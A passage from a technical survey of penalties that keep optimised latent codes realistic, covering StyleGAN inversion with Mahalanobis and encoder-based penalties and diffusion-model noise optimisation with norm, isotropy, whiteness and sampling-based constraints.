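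## Finding StyleGAN codes for real photographs

DGN-AM's length penalty was hard to justify because nobody had a formula for the distribution of fc6 codes. The layers that generate StyleGAN's images also receive codes whose distribution has no formula, but a researcher can generate as many of these codes as necessary and fit a distribution to them. A penalty can then depend on how unusual a code is, not just on its length.

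People invert StyleGAN mainly to edit photographs. They search for a code that reproduces a portrait, move the code in a direction that changes age or head pose, and decode the result. The edit also tests the code, because the edited picture comes from a new point whose output was never compared with a photograph during the search.

### Z, W and W+

StyleGAN starts from a random code z with 512 entries and rescales it to a length of √512. A mapping network of eight fully connected layers turns z into a second code, w, also with 512 entries. A synthesis network then generates the image, using w at every layer to adjust the strength of that layer's features. Z is the space of z codes, and W is the space of w codes.

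Because StyleGAN rescales z to a fixed length, z and 3z give the same picture. A search can reduce a penalty on the length of z to almost nothing without changing the image, so the penalty doesn't exclude any images. It only affects the speed of the search. In plain gradient descent, halving the length of z doubles the gradient of the image loss. A step of a given size also turns the shorter code through about twice the angle, so the direction changes about four times as fast.

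The length of w does affect the picture, but W has no fixed radius. The mapping network learned the distribution of w during training, and the codes spread much further in some directions than in others.

A single w has 512 entries, too few to describe most photographs accurately. Image2StyleGAN (Abdal, Qin and Wonka, 2019) searches for a separate w for each layer. A generator of 1,024 × 1,024 pixel images has 18 such layers, so the full code has 18 × 512 = 9,216 entries and lies in a larger space called W+. The mapping network produces one w at a time, which StyleGAN normally copies to all 18 layers. These copied codes form a surface of at most 512 dimensions within the 9,216 dimensions of W+, so the mapping network never produces almost all of the codes in W+.

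Wulff and Torralba (2020), in *Improving Inversion and Generation Diversity in StyleGAN using a Gaussianized Latent Space*, report that a generator trained only on faces can draw a car when given a code from W+. Interpolating between the car's code and a face's code produces mostly noise. They also found a subtler form of this problem with photographs of faces, whose codes often fell in regions where interpolation produced distorted images.

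A code can match its target exactly and still decode badly after a small edit. Suppose a generator multiplies two code entries, w₁ and w₂, to produce a single output, and the target is 0.5. The codes (0.5, 1) and (50, 0.01) both match exactly, but adding 0.1 to the second entry raises the output to 0.55 for the first code and 5.5 for the second. The reconstruction error is zero for both codes before the edit, so selecting the first requires a penalty. StyleGAN has some of this structure, since the code for each layer rescales features that earlier layers have already rescaled.

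### Distance in standard deviations

Zhu, Abdal and colleagues (2020) based the penalty they proposed in *Improved StyleGAN Embedding* on a statistical study of W. They drew a million codes and found that the individual entries had heavily skewed distributions. The last operation in the mapping network is a leaky ReLU, which multiplies negative numbers by 0.2, so they multiplied the negative entries of w by 5 to undo it. The entries of the resulting code, x, had roughly bell-shaped distributions. Wulff and Torralba had published the same transformation a few months earlier.

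The entries of x are still correlated and have different variances. Zhu and colleagues removed both effects by whitening. They computed the mean μ and the covariance matrix Σ of the sampled codes, and used principal component analysis to write Σ = UΛUᵀ. The columns of U are perpendicular directions, and the diagonal matrix Λ holds the variance along each one. The whitened code is

v = Λ^(−½)Uᵀ(x − μ).

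Every entry of v has mean 0 and variance 1 over the sampled codes, and the entries are uncorrelated. Its squared length is

‖v‖² = (x − μ)ᵀΣ⁻¹(x − μ),

the squared Mahalanobis distance of x from the mean.

Suppose x varies in only two directions, with variances of 9 and 0.04. Moving one unit from the mean in the first direction adds 1/9 ≈ 0.11 to ‖v‖², and moving one unit in the second adds 1/0.04 = 25. An L2 penalty on x − μ would add 1 in either case.

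The penalty therefore pulls a code towards the mean more strongly in directions where the variance is small. Suppose the photograph fits best one unit from the mean in both directions, the loss is the squared distance from that point, and λ = 0.1. The search then settles at 1/(1 + λ/variance) units from the mean in each direction, which is 0.99 in the first, where StyleGAN's own codes vary widely, and 0.29 in the second, where they vary little.

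For W+, Zhu and colleagues whitened each of the 18 codes separately and minimised

L(I, G(w⁺)) + λ‖v‖²,

where I is the photograph, w⁺ holds the 18 codes and v their whitened versions. The loss L adds pixel error to LPIPS, a distance between the features that a trained network computes from two images. (The paper's formula for the 18 codes has Λ⁻¹ in place of Λ^(−½). This is probably a misprint, since it would not give unit variances.)

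### How Gaussian are the codes?

If the whitened codes were exactly Gaussian, ‖v‖²/2 would be their negative log density up to a constant. Two standard tests on 1,000 samples rejected Gaussianity at the 5% level. When tested individually, the distributions along only 219 of the 512 principal directions passed. The codes cannot be exactly Gaussian, because z lies on a sphere and the mapping network can only produce codes of bounded size from it.

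Zhu and colleagues tested the Gaussian approximation by sampling codes from it in the whitened space, converting them back to w and decoding them. The resulting images had an FID of 3.28, compared with 2.81 for images from StyleGAN2's own codes. When they instead fitted a Gaussian directly to W, the FID was 76.63.

The leaky ReLU accounts for a difference of this size. If an entry of x has a standard Gaussian distribution, it has a mean of 0.32 and a standard deviation of 0.65 after the leaky ReLU. A Gaussian with this mean and standard deviation falls below −1 about 2% of the time, which would affect about ten of the 512 entries in every code. In the real mapping network, x would have to be −5 to produce w = −1, which practically never happens.

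The low FID shows that typical samples from the fitted Gaussian decode well. It is weaker support for the penalty, which is smallest at the mean, the single most probable code. Typical codes have an average ‖v‖² of 512, so most of them lie in a shell well away from the mean. This matters less in StyleGAN than it might elsewhere, because moving codes towards the mean usually improves the pictures, though it also makes them less varied.

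The FID test also used a single w for all layers. The penalty on W+ adds up 18 separate distances, so it treats the 18 codes as independent. Eighteen ordinary codes drawn independently would therefore have an ordinary penalty, but Zhu and colleagues report that such codes give poor pictures. They tried extra terms to keep the codes similar but saw no consistent improvement.

### Results on 120 photographs

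Zhu and colleagues plotted the reconstruction loss and ‖v‖² during the search. Without the penalty, ‖v‖² kept growing while the reconstruction hardly improved. Adding the penalty kept ‖v‖² low and made the reconstruction only slightly worse. Most of the distance from ordinary codes therefore barely improved the match. In one search without the penalty, a portrait's eyes looked realistic at first but not after 800 steps.

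They then compared inversion methods on 120 photographs from the website Unsplash. Workers on Amazon Mechanical Turk saw pairs of results and chose the one in each pair that did the task better with fewer artefacts. The last four columns give the share who preferred the penalised method (λ = 0.005) to the method in each row. With 120 responses per comparison, shares above 60% or below 40% are statistically significant.

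| Method | PSNR | FID | Reconstruction | Age edit | Pose edit | Lighting edit |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Image2StyleGAN, W+ without penalty | 23.45 | 36.60 | 39.2% | 80.0% | 69.2% | 79.2% |
| StyleGAN2's own search, in W | 19.47 | 46.49 | 58.3% | 57.5% | 55.0% | 64.2% |
| PULSE, on a sphere in Z | 21.63 | 64.63 | 83.3% | 64.2% | 69.2% | 76.7% |
| StyleGAN2Encoder, W+ with an L1 penalty | 22.50 | 70.70 | 71.7% | 97.5% | 79.2% | 88.3% |
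| pSp, a trained encoder into W+ | 21.35 | 54.80 | 55.0% | 47.1% | 58.4% | 52.9% |
| Penalised, λ = 0.001 | 23.00 | 43.99 | – | – | – | – |
| Penalised, λ = 0.005 | 21.45 | 49.91 | – | – | – | – |
| Penalised, λ = 0.01 | 20.64 | 53.89 | – | – | – | – |

Image2StyleGAN is the closest thing to an unpenalised version of the search. People preferred its reconstructions but strongly preferred the penalised search's edits. One photograph shows a woman with a nose ring, which the generator cannot draw properly. Image2StyleGAN produced an artefact in place of the ring, while the penalised search left the ring out. Image2StyleGAN also uses a different perceptual loss, so these differences may not be due to the penalty alone.

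The gap was even wider in two tasks where the target leaves part of the picture undetermined. When the target was a greyscale photograph, 95% preferred the penalised method's colours, and when it was a 32 × 32 pixel thumbnail, 94% preferred its enlargement. Many codes fit such targets, which may give the penalty more influence on the result. But an incomplete target does not always widen the gap. When half of the photograph was missing, 65.8% preferred the penalised method's completion, a smaller majority than for any of the three edits.

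Being near the centre of the whitened space evidently does not guarantee that a code will edit well. StyleGAN2Encoder uses an L1 penalty, which adds up the absolute values of the code's entries. When Zhu and colleagues plotted the distribution of one whitened entry for each method, StyleGAN2Encoder and pSp had the narrowest distributions, yet StyleGAN2Encoder's edits were the least popular of all. The L1 penalty may not be the cause, because the method differs in several other ways, including its losses and its early stopping.

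Zhu and colleagues' results do not support the claim that the penalty improves interpolation in W+. They interpolated linearly between the codes of pairs of photographs and measured the FID of 2,500 decoded images against the original 120 photographs. Image2StyleGAN scored 43.03 and the penalised method 48.61 (lower is better). However, 120 images are far too few for a reliable FID, and some of the decoded images were only a tenth of the way from one photograph to the other, which favours whichever method reconstructs better.

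To choose λ, Zhu and colleagues ran another user study comparing the three weights, 0.001, 0.005 and 0.01. For reconstruction, participants chose the weakest, 0.001, in 71.7% of its comparisons. For age edits, they chose 0.005 in 60.0% and 0.001 in only 33.3%. For pose edits, 0.001 was slightly ahead. The researchers recommended 0.005, which averaged 53.9%, against 53.6% for 0.01 and 42.5% for 0.001. These averages seem to leave out reconstruction. Including it gives 53.0% for 0.005, 48.7% for 0.01 and 48.3% for 0.001, which supports their choice more clearly.

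The weights are hard to carry over to other software because the code may not compute the penalty as the formula states. The formula sums the squares of all 9,216 entries, so ‖v‖² is about 9,216 for an ordinary code, and λ = 0.005 gives a penalty of about 46. LPIPS at that setting was only 0.25. Either the search ended far closer to the mean than ordinary codes lie, or the software averages over the entries, which would reduce the penalty for an ordinary code to about 0.005.

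### Checking against known codes

Wulff and Torralba tested the same penalty, with λ = 10⁻⁴, by generating four kinds of images from codes in W+, inverting them, and measuring how far the recovered codes were from the true ones. They also inverted real photographs. Each group had 20 images. The table reports photograph error as LPIPS.

| Images | Photograph error, no penalty | Photograph error, penalty | Distance to true code, no penalty | Distance to true code, penalty |
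|---|---|---|---|---|
| Faces | 0.15 | 0.20 | 228 | 31 |
| Cars | 0.11 | 0.15 | 316 | 60 |
| Horses | 0.15 | 0.22 | 493 | 151 |
| Churches | 0.13 | 0.21 | 415 | 102 |

The norm penalty raised the error on photographs by a third or more but brought the recovered codes three to seven times closer to the true ones. When interpolating between recovered codes, the penalty also made the midpoint pictures closer to those from the true codes, even for horses and churches, where it had made the endpoints worse.

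This test is better evidence than FID on a small sample because each picture has a true code to compare against. But it is biased towards the penalty, since the true codes came from the distribution that the penalty describes. A real photograph has no true code, and its best code may be unusual.

### Spheres, clipping and the mean code

PULSE (Menon et al., 2020) searches for latent codes on the surface of a sphere. Zhu and colleagues object that the sphere holds only some of the good codes, and they show that repeated runs on one photograph give very different faces. If the search runs in Z, as they describe it, restricting it to a sphere excludes no images, because StyleGAN rescales z to a fixed length. PULSE's poor match to the photograph would then come from Z's limited capacity and the random starting point. PULSE had slightly better pixel accuracy (PSNR) than the penalised method at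 λ = 0.005, but 83.3% of people preferred the penalised reconstructions.

A hard limit can also apply to each whitened entry, as in Kang, Kim and Cho's *GAN Inversion for Out-of-Range Images with Geometric Transformations* (2021), which clips every entry to within five standard deviations of the mean after each step. For Gaussian codes this limit is very loose, since only about one ordinary code in 3,400 has any entry outside it. It prevents extreme single entries, like the one in the (50, 0.01) example, but like DGN-AM's clipping, it allows all the entries to reach the limit together. If all 512 did, the whitened code would be five times its usual length.

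Shrinking towards the mean code is simpler still. StyleGAN's truncation trick replaces w with

w′ = w̄ + ψ(w − w̄),

where w̄ is the average of w and ψ is less than 1. It needs no search, but it shrinks every direction by the same factor. With ψ = 0.7, a code loses 30% of its displacement in common directions as well as rare ones, including whatever makes the portrait resemble the person. The Mahalanobis penalty avoids much of this loss by shrinking mainly the rare directions.

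The mean code can help even without shrinking the final code toward it. *In-Domain GAN Inversion for Faithful Reconstruction and Editability* (Zhu, Shen and colleagues, 2023) trained an encoder with w̄ added to its output, so the encoder had to learn only how each face differs from the average. This reduced its mean squared error from 0.074 to 0.036 and the FID of interpolated images from 70.69 to 52.52. Training without the mean often failed, so much of the benefit probably comes from a better starting point.

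### An encoder as the penalty

The same group had earlier used an encoder to judge whether a code was in range. Zhu, Shen and colleagues (2020), in *In-Domain GAN Inversion for Real Image Editing*, kept the generator fixed and trained an encoder E on real photographs. The training rewarded accurate pixels and features in the decoded picture G(E(x)), and a discriminator pushed that picture to look real. A search for each photograph x then starts from E(x) and minimises

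‖x − G(w)‖ + λ_F‖F(x) − F(G(w))‖ + λ_dom‖w − E(G(w))‖,

where F computes features with a trained network. The last term is the distance between the current code and the code that the encoder assigns to the current picture. It closely resembles the prior term in the joint versions of PPGN, where E(G(h)) also served as the target for a code h. An unusual code that draws an ordinary face gets a high penalty, because the encoder would have described that face with an ordinary code.

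This penalty needs no assumption about the shape of the code distribution, but it depends on an encoder trained on only one kind of photograph. The 2023 paper compares the in-domain method with Image2StyleGAN on 5,000 face photographs. Image2StyleGAN had half the mean squared error, 0.026 against 0.053. The in-domain method had lower, and therefore better, FID scores: 15.07 against 25.35 for reconstructions, 17.36 against 31.56 for edits, and 46.56 against 77.54 for interpolations. It also took 8 seconds per image instead of 290.

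When Zhu, Shen and colleagues added clouds to photographs of towers by editing their Image2StyleGAN codes, the edit blurred the tower as well as the sky. The same edit to codes from their own in-domain method barely changed the tower. They also used both methods to reconstruct a cat and a bedroom with a face generator. The Image2StyleGAN reconstructions were recognisable, while the in-domain ones still had the outline of a human face. That is a failure if the goal is to copy the picture, but it is what a penalty that keeps codes in range should do, since the generator has learned nothing about bedrooms that an edit could use.

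### Fidelity against editability

These experiments all show some version of a trade-off in which a code that reproduces a photograph more exactly tends to produce worse pictures after an edit. Zhu, Shen and colleagues showed this by varying only the weight λ_dom, which they eventually set to 2, and then adding eyeglasses to the faces. With a weight of 0, the reconstructions were the most accurate but the glasses looked poor. Raising the weight to 40 improved the glasses but made the faces match less well.

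In the 2023 paper, they varied the size of the code instead. They took the random noise maps that StyleGAN adds to its features to create fine detail, such as stray hairs, and replaced them block by block with values that the encoder computes from the photograph.

| Noise maps replaced | Mean squared error | FID of interpolations |
|---|---|---|
| First block | 0.068 | 41.89 |
| First three blocks | 0.047 | 44.29 |
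| First five blocks | 0.010 | 49.58 |
| All seven blocks | 0.00038 | 58.26 |

With all seven blocks, the encoder passes 181,920 numbers to the generator to describe a picture of 196,608 pixel values. It can therefore nearly copy the pixels while learning almost nothing about faces. Edits to the code then change only part of what determines the picture, and the copied detail no longer fits the edited picture.

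Zhu, Shen and colleagues conclude that the trade-off must exist, because the generator can't produce an exact match for a real photograph from ordinary codes alone, so an exact match needs information from outside them. Their argument holds for a fixed generator and photographs outside its range. For a picture that the generator made, the true code gives both a perfect match and normal edits, and Wulff and Torralba's penalty often improved both for such pictures. The trade-off comes from the part of a photograph that the generator can't produce, so a better generator should reduce it.

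### Trying to escape the trade-off

Most face generators learn from portraits aligned in the same position, so a shifted or rotated photograph is outside their range. To represent the extra information in such photographs, Kang and colleagues replaced the codes for the earliest layers with a feature map, a grid of 8 × 8 or 16 × 16 positions that determines the coarse layout. Shifting the grid shifts the picture, while the remaining codes in W+ act on the whole image and can still control its style.

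Clipping kept the whitened codes within their limits, but the feature map still drifted out of range, and a test edit that swapped in another picture's style failed. Kang and colleagues had to add a second penalty, the squared distance between the feature map and an encoder's first estimate of it. Evidently, a penalty on one part of a code can still let another part drift out of range.

Katsumata, Vo and colleagues, in *Revisiting Latent Space of GAN Inversion for Robust Real Image Editing*, point out another weakness of penalties in the whitened space. The penalty acts only during the search, before the code is edited in W or W+. At best it protects the area around the code, and a large edit can still leave the range.

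They kept the feature map but replaced the remaining w codes with separate z codes, one per layer. They rescaled each z to length √512 after every search step and every edit. On a standard set of celebrity portraits, the mean squared error was 0.0165, almost the same as the 0.0162 of Kang and colleagues' method. Separate z codes without the feature map gave 0.0680, so the feature map accounts for most of the accuracy.

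Katsumata and colleagues' edited faces degraded much less at high edit strength than those from methods that edit in W+. Their FID levelled off as the edits grew stronger, while that of the W+ methods kept getting worse. Some of this follows from the geometry. An edit of strength α in direction n turns z into √512(z + αn)/‖z + αn‖, which approaches √512·n/‖n‖ as α grows. Past a certain strength the code hardly moves, so the picture hardly changes. They partly allowed for this by comparing how well faces kept their identity at equal changes in a measured attribute, such as smiling, and their method still did better. They did not test whether each direction changes only the attribute it should.

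The picture probably stays realistic because an edited z still passes through the mapping network, which turns it into the kind of w the synthesis layers were trained on. The rescaling is probably not the reason, since StyleGAN rescales z in any case. The separate codes for different layers may still form an unlikely combination, and only its own penalty keeps the feature map in range.

Research on inversion has largely shifted to diffusion models, but penalties on style codes remain in use. In *Generative Fields*, He, Henderson and Pugeault (2025) trained a network to change the pose and expression of faces generated by StyleGAN2 to match those of a second face. The network edits style channels, the 4,928 numbers that StyleGAN2 computes from w to adjust individual features in a 256 × 256 pixel image. A landmark detector checks whether the edited face has the right pose and expression. During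 training, the edits drifted towards malformed faces in which the detector still found landmarks in the right places, much like fooling images that score well on a classifier.

He and colleagues added the penalty

Σᵢ (sᵢ − μᵢ)²/2σᵢ²,

where sᵢ is the value of channel i, and μᵢ and σᵢ are its mean and standard deviation over generated faces. This is half the squared Mahalanobis distance with all correlations left out. In their ablation, the FID fell from 8.52 to 4.48 with the penalty, and a score for keeping the person's identity rose from 0.77 to 0.83. The pose error rose from 1.62 to 2.33 and the expression error from 0.016 to 0.022. Adding a loss for the angle of the head brought the pose error back to 1.67 and raised the FID only to 4.89.

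Leaving out the correlations makes the penalty easy to compute, but it then does not detect unusual combinations of values. Suppose two channels have unit variance and a correlation of 0.9. Raising both by 1 is ordinary and gives a squared Mahalanobis distance of 1.05, while raising one by 1 and lowering the other by 1 is rare and gives 20. The simplified formula gives 2 in both cases, before halving. There must be many such rare combinations among the style channels, because StyleGAN2 normally computes all 4,928 values from the 512 entries of one w. An edit that changes the channels separately can produce sets of values that no w would give.

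## Optimising the starting noise of a diffusion model

A diffusion model's code is pure Gaussian noise, so its distribution is known exactly, whereas the distribution of StyleGAN's W codes has to be fitted. However, the size of the noise code makes it difficult to work with. It has as many entries as the image or a compressed version of it, and a model that generates short videos can need nearly a million.

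To train a diffusion model, researchers mix an image x with Gaussian noise ε to get αx + σε, and teach a network to predict ε from the mixture. They do this at many noise levels, from slight grain to almost pure noise. To generate an image, the sampler starts from noise alone. At each step, it uses the network's prediction to estimate the clean image, then mixes that estimate with slightly less noise than before. After perhaps 50 steps, no noise remains. The deterministic version adds no randomness after the start, so the starting noise z and the text prompt determine the image. Some newer models turn the starting noise into an image in one step. In both cases, the whole process acts as a generator G with z as its code.

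People search for the starting noise z in two ways. In inversion, they look for the noise that would produce a given photograph, usually by running the denoising steps backwards. In optimisation against a score, they look for noise whose image a second network rates highly, such as a network that predicts how attractive a picture is to people. The second method is activation maximisation with the rating in place of a unit's response.

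### High scores for unnatural images

The simplest search against a score r repeats the update

z′ = z + η∇r(G(z)),

where η is the step size and ∇ the gradient with respect to the noise. Zhai, Singh and colleagues (2025), in *MIRA*, report that it often produces oversaturated, high-contrast images that score highly but look unrealistic. One of their examples uses direct noise optimisation (DNO), a method by Tang and colleagues. They asked for an image of a fly and optimised an aesthetic rating. The rating went up, but the picture no longer showed a fly. When they rewarded darkness instead, DNO made the images almost completely black and lost details from the prompt, such as a white cat.

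Some of these failures come from noise outside the training range, which gives the network mixtures unlike any it learned from. *STRESSDREAM* (Seo, Veer and colleagues, 2026) shows videos generated from such noise in which people blur or turn into vehicles. Other failures come from the score, because a rating network can overrate strange images, as classifiers do with fooling images. The darkness score correctly rates a black picture as dark, but it doesn't measure whether the picture shows a cat. A penalty on the noise can prevent the first kind of failure but does little about the second, because ordinary noise may also produce an image that the score overrates.

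### What a length penalty does to noise

A common remedy is the chi penalty on length. The search then maximises

r(G(z)) + λ[(d − 1) log‖z‖ − ‖z‖²/2],

where d is the number of entries. The penalty's gradient points along z itself, so it can lengthen or shorten the noise but has no effect on its pattern. (Min, Choi and colleagues (2025), in *ORIGEN*, print log‖z‖² instead of log‖z‖. This is probably a slip, since it would make the preferred length √2 times too long.)

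According to Seo and colleagues, norm penalties were enough to keep diffusion images plausible in three earlier methods: one by Samuel and colleagues (2023), ReNO by Eyring and colleagues (2024), and DNO. DNO is a doubtful example, because Hwang, Min and colleagues (2026), in *NoiseTilt*, list it among the methods that also control how the noise entries relate to each other in space.

A length penalty might be enough for a short search because the noise changes so little. The driving model that Seo and colleagues use takes noise with 921,600 entries, whose length is nearly always within 2 or 3 of √921,600 = 960. Their algorithm takes 20 steps and limits each to a length of 1, so the noise moves by at most 20, about 2% of its length, and keeps nearly all of its original random pattern.

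The length is also a weak check on whether the noise still resembles a random sample. If the noise moves 20 units at right angles to the starting vector, its length grows by only about 20²/(2 × 960) = 0.2. A random sample has a component of about 1 along any direction chosen in advance. The search could raise that component to 20, twenty standard deviations from the mean, and the length would still look ordinary.

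### Climbing to the nearest peak

Min and colleagues object to the search itself. They wanted to generate images of objects facing a chosen direction. Their score uses one network to find each object in the image and another, OrientAnything, to estimate the probability of each possible angle. The score rises as these probabilities get closer to a narrow peak at the desired angle. They generate the images with FLUX-Schnell in one step.

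The argument combines the score and the norm penalty into a single function Φ(z), which gradient ascent climbs until it reaches a peak. This peak may not be a high one, and searches from different starts may end at the same few peaks, which reduces variety. Unlike an L2 penalty, the chi penalty doesn't pull the noise towards the origin, but the search still ends at a point on or near the sphere selected for its score, not at a typical sample.

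Min and colleagues propose drawing samples instead. They look for the distribution p of noise that maximises

E[r(G(z))] − α KL(p ‖ q),

where E is the average over p, q is the standard Gaussian, and KL is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, which measures how far one distribution is from another. The solution is

p(z) ∝ exp(−‖z‖²/2) · exp(r(G(z))/α).

This multiplies the Gaussian density by a factor that favours high scores, and α determines how strongly. To sample from it, they use a Langevin update, as PPGN did for fc6 codes:

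z′ = √(1 − γ) z + γη∇r(G(z)) + √γ ε,

where η = 1/(2α) and ε is fresh Gaussian noise. If the score is constant, the fresh noise exactly offsets the shrinkage, so Gaussian noise stays Gaussian in every respect, including its length and the arrangement of its entries, without a separate penalty for each property. With γ = 0.3, each update keeps 84% of the old noise, and after 13 updates only about a tenth of the original is left. Any structure that the score adds fades at the same rate unless the score keeps renewing it. The fresh noise can also carry the search away from a low peak.

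They compared this with ReNO, which uses gradient ascent and a norm penalty. Both methods used the same generator and score, with 50 evaluations per image. VQA-Score measures how well an image matches its prompt, and PickScore predicts which images people prefer. Higher is better for both.

| Test | Method | Within 22.5° of target | Average error | VQA-Score | PickScore |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
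| One object | ReNO | 79.6% | 20.6° | 0.663 | 0.212 |
| One object | Sampling, fixed steps | 85.4% | 18.3° | 0.732 | 0.224 |
| One object | Sampling, adaptive steps | 87.1% | 17.4° | 0.735 | 0.224 |
| Several objects | ReNO | 47.8% | 46.0° | 0.756 | 0.223 |
| Several objects | Sampling, fixed steps | 67.9% | 29.7° | 0.804 | 0.225 |
| Several objects | Sampling, adaptive steps | 69.2% | 28.4° | 0.807 | 0.225 |

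The adaptive version takes smaller steps when the score is high, but this makes little difference compared with switching from ascent to sampling. The advantage of sampling is much larger with several objects, perhaps because the score then has more low peaks where ascent can stop.

This is a fairly direct test of the norm penalty against an alternative, but OrientAnything both guided the searches and graded the results, so a search that exploited its errors would count as a success. VQA-Score and PickScore are better evidence here, since neither guided the search. Min and colleagues also ran a study with 100 participants, in which 58.18% chose their images over those of two systems trained to control orientation, but the study did not include ReNO. They gave the norm penalty a single weight, 0.01, so ReNO might do better with another.

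Their algorithm also returns the highest-scoring of the 50 images, so the final image isn't a typical draw from p. In a test with four basic views, steering lowered FLUX-Schnell's PickScore from 0.229 to 0.220.

### Isotropy and whiteness

Seo and colleagues keep gradient ascent but penalise more than the noise vector's length. They work with video models that predict what a car's or robot's cameras will see if it carries out a planned action. To find out whether the action could go wrong, they search for noise that produces a video of an accident. A vision-language model answers a question about each video, such as whether coffee beans spilled. The score is the log probability of "yes" minus that of "no". The search is useful only if the accident is possible under the video model.

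Computing the exact gradient through 50 denoising steps takes too much memory for the driving model, so Seo and colleagues calculate how the video should change, scale that change, and add it directly to the noise. In a smaller model that could run both methods, only the shortcut raised the score. But the shortcut also adds image-like structure to the noise, which may be one reason their searches need more than a length penalty.

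They use three penalties. The first is the shell penalty on length. The isotropy penalty shuffles the entries at random and divides them into m blocks of k entries, z₁ to z_m. It then computes

Σ̂ = (1/m) Σᵢ zᵢzᵢᵀ,

which should be close to the identity matrix I for Gaussian noise. The penalty is the sum of the squared entries of Σ̂ − I, divided by k and averaged over many shuffles. The whiteness penalty measures how much power the noise has at each spatial frequency, averages the power within frequency bands, and takes the variance across the bands. White noise has equal expected power at all frequencies, so this variance should be small.

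The isotropy penalty can detect unusual codes that the shell penalty misses, such as the all-ones code. With d = 1,024 and k = 16, this code has a shell penalty of zero but an isotropy penalty of 15, because every entry of Σ̂ is 1. Genuine noise has an average isotropy penalty of (k + 1)/m = 17/64, or about 0.27.

Seo and colleagues introduce the isotropy term partly to guard against local correlations, but the shuffling prevents it from doing this well. Averaged over all possible shuffles, the penalty depends only on which values the noise contains, not on where they are. Sorting a genuine sample so that its values rise smoothly from one side of the image to the other changes neither its length nor its average isotropy penalty. The whiteness penalty detects the change because a smooth ramp has most of its power at low frequencies. None of the three compares the noise in one video frame with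 the noise in the next, so the same white noise copied into all 25 frames could pass.

The paper's most informative experiment uses a small simulated car whose steering reverses at random 20% of the time. The true range of outcomes can be computed, so each imagined accident can be checked to see whether it could really happen. The experiment covered 5,000 combinations of starting position and steering commands, with 10,000 simulated runs for each. With all three penalties, the search found most of the possible accidents and produced few impossible ones, whereas without them it often produced impossible ones.

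They then removed the penalties one at a time. In the table, a very negative length value means that the noise had an improbable length. The last column is a separate network's estimate of how far the generated images are from the training images (lower is closer).

| Noise | Log density of length, worst case | Whiteness penalty | Distance from training images |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random, no search | −7.6 | 0.03 | 167.1 |
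| Search, all three penalties | −6.3 | 0.00 | 171.7 |
| Search, no whiteness penalty | −6.3 | 0.11 | 172.2 |
| Search, no isotropy penalty | −5.6 | 0.11 | 187.3 |
| Search, no norm penalty | −31.7 | 0.06 | 206.1 |
| Search, no penalties | −717.6 | 0.36 | 696.6 |

The norm penalty matters most in this experiment. A log density of −31.7 corresponds to noise about 16% too long or too short, and −717.6 to noise nearly twice its usual length, assuming the noise grew rather than shrank. The isotropy penalty also constrains length, because the diagonal of Σ̂ adds up to ‖z‖²/m, so the table may understate the norm penalty's effect.

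Seo and colleagues did not test the norm penalty alone. Their closest test combined it with the whiteness penalty and left out isotropy. This prevented about 96% of the increase in distance that occurs with no penalties, compared with 99% for all three. Adding whiteness to the other two made almost no difference. The results support the claim that length isn't the only statistic that matters, but they come from a noise vector of 1,024 entries, and the argument for the extra penalties depends on much larger vectors.

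The distance measure also has a weak theoretical basis. It is the squared length of the output of a network trained to predict the noise paired with each training image. The pairing was random, so the image contains no information about the noise, and the best prediction is zero. The distance measure therefore reflects the network's errors, which probably grow on unfamiliar images, rather than a probability density.

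For the driving model, Seo and colleagues tested the penalties only as a group. Removing them all lowered both the quality of the videos and their match to the requested event. In tests on robot manipulation, the penalised search detected 94% of task failures, compared with 54% for random generation with the same budget. The search also failed, as it should, to make beans spill from a closed coffee bag and to produce convincing collisions with a driving model that had not been trained on collisions. This is good evidence that it stayed within what the video model could normally generate.

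### Soft penalties and hard constraints

Hwang and colleagues criticise all penalties of this kind for being soft. Each encourages one property of Gaussian noise but doesn't guarantee it, and a strong enough score gradient can outweigh the penalty.

A projection enforces the property exactly by moving the noise to a nearby point that has it. The simplest projection rescales the noise to length √d. Seo and colleagues do this as a safeguard whenever the length differs from √d by more than 3. An earlier method, WGNC, is stricter. According to Hwang and colleagues, it takes the Fourier transform of the score's gradient, divides the result into blocks, and sets the length of every block to a fixed value.

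One objection to exact constraints is that they also distort noise that was already acceptable, by an amount that depends on the block size. Rescaling all 921,600 entries of the driving model's noise together typically changes them by less than 0.1%. A block of 16 Gaussian entries has a length of about 4 with a standard deviation of 0.7, so forcing that length to exactly 4 typically changes the entries by more than 10%. Block lengths vary in genuine noise, and a constraint that removes this variation makes the noise too regular.

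Soft penalties can have the same fault if they are lowest for perfectly regular noise. In the car experiment, the whiteness penalty was 0.03 for random noise but 0.00 after the search, so the optimised noise had a flatter spectrum than random noise. For the robot model, k and m are both 240, and the printed formula gives random noise an average isotropy penalty of about 1. A heavy weight on this penalty would push it well below 1. Seo and colleagues used a weight of only 0.1 for this model.

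Hwang and colleagues' solution is a projection onto confidence intervals. It leaves a statistic alone if its value is within the range expected of Gaussian noise, and adjusts it only if it is outside. They apply this to samplers that add fresh noise at every step,

x′ = μ + σε,

where μ is the network's estimate of the next, slightly cleaner mixture. The usual way to steer such a sampler is to add λ∇r to μ. Measured from the original μ, the added noise is then ε + (λ/σ)∇r, which no longer looks Gaussian if the gradient is large or structured. Hwang and colleagues leave μ unchanged and replace ε with

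√ρ w + √(1 − ρ) ε,

where w is the gradient after their projection and ρ, between 0 and 1, sets the strength of the steering. If w were an independent Gaussian sample, this mixture would be exactly Gaussian. In fact w is calculated from the score, so it can only resemble such a sample in the statistics that the projection controls.

When they optimised an aesthetic rating, they needed only 25 network evaluations to exceed the rating that the best competing method reached with 500. They report no loss of image quality. The rating alone would not establish this, as the example of the missing fly shows.

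### Similar noise, different images

Zhai and colleagues argue that no constraint on the noise is sufficient. They prove that two noise vectors can be close even when the distributions of images they produce are not, and they show examples where a tiny change to the noise gives a very different picture. The same thing happens with the one-number generator G(z) = tanh(1000z), which decodes the nearly identical codes 0.001 and −0.001 to 0.76 and −0.76.

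The proof applies most clearly to methods that keep the noise near its starting point. Norm and whiteness penalties only keep the noise similar to a Gaussian sample, so it can still move to a different sample, which should produce a different image. The stronger evidence against these penalties is that DNO lost the fly and the cat despite its penalty on the noise.

Zhai and colleagues therefore penalise the change in the images. Writing z₀ for the starting noise, they want to minimise

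−r + β KL(p(x | z) ‖ p(x | z₀)),

where p(x | z) is the distribution of images that a sampler with random steps produces from z. This divergence is too hard to compute, so they replace it with S₀ − S, where

S = Σₜ σₜ²‖∇log p(xₜ)‖²

adds up the squared gradient of the log density over the denoising steps from z, and S₀ is the same sum from z₀.

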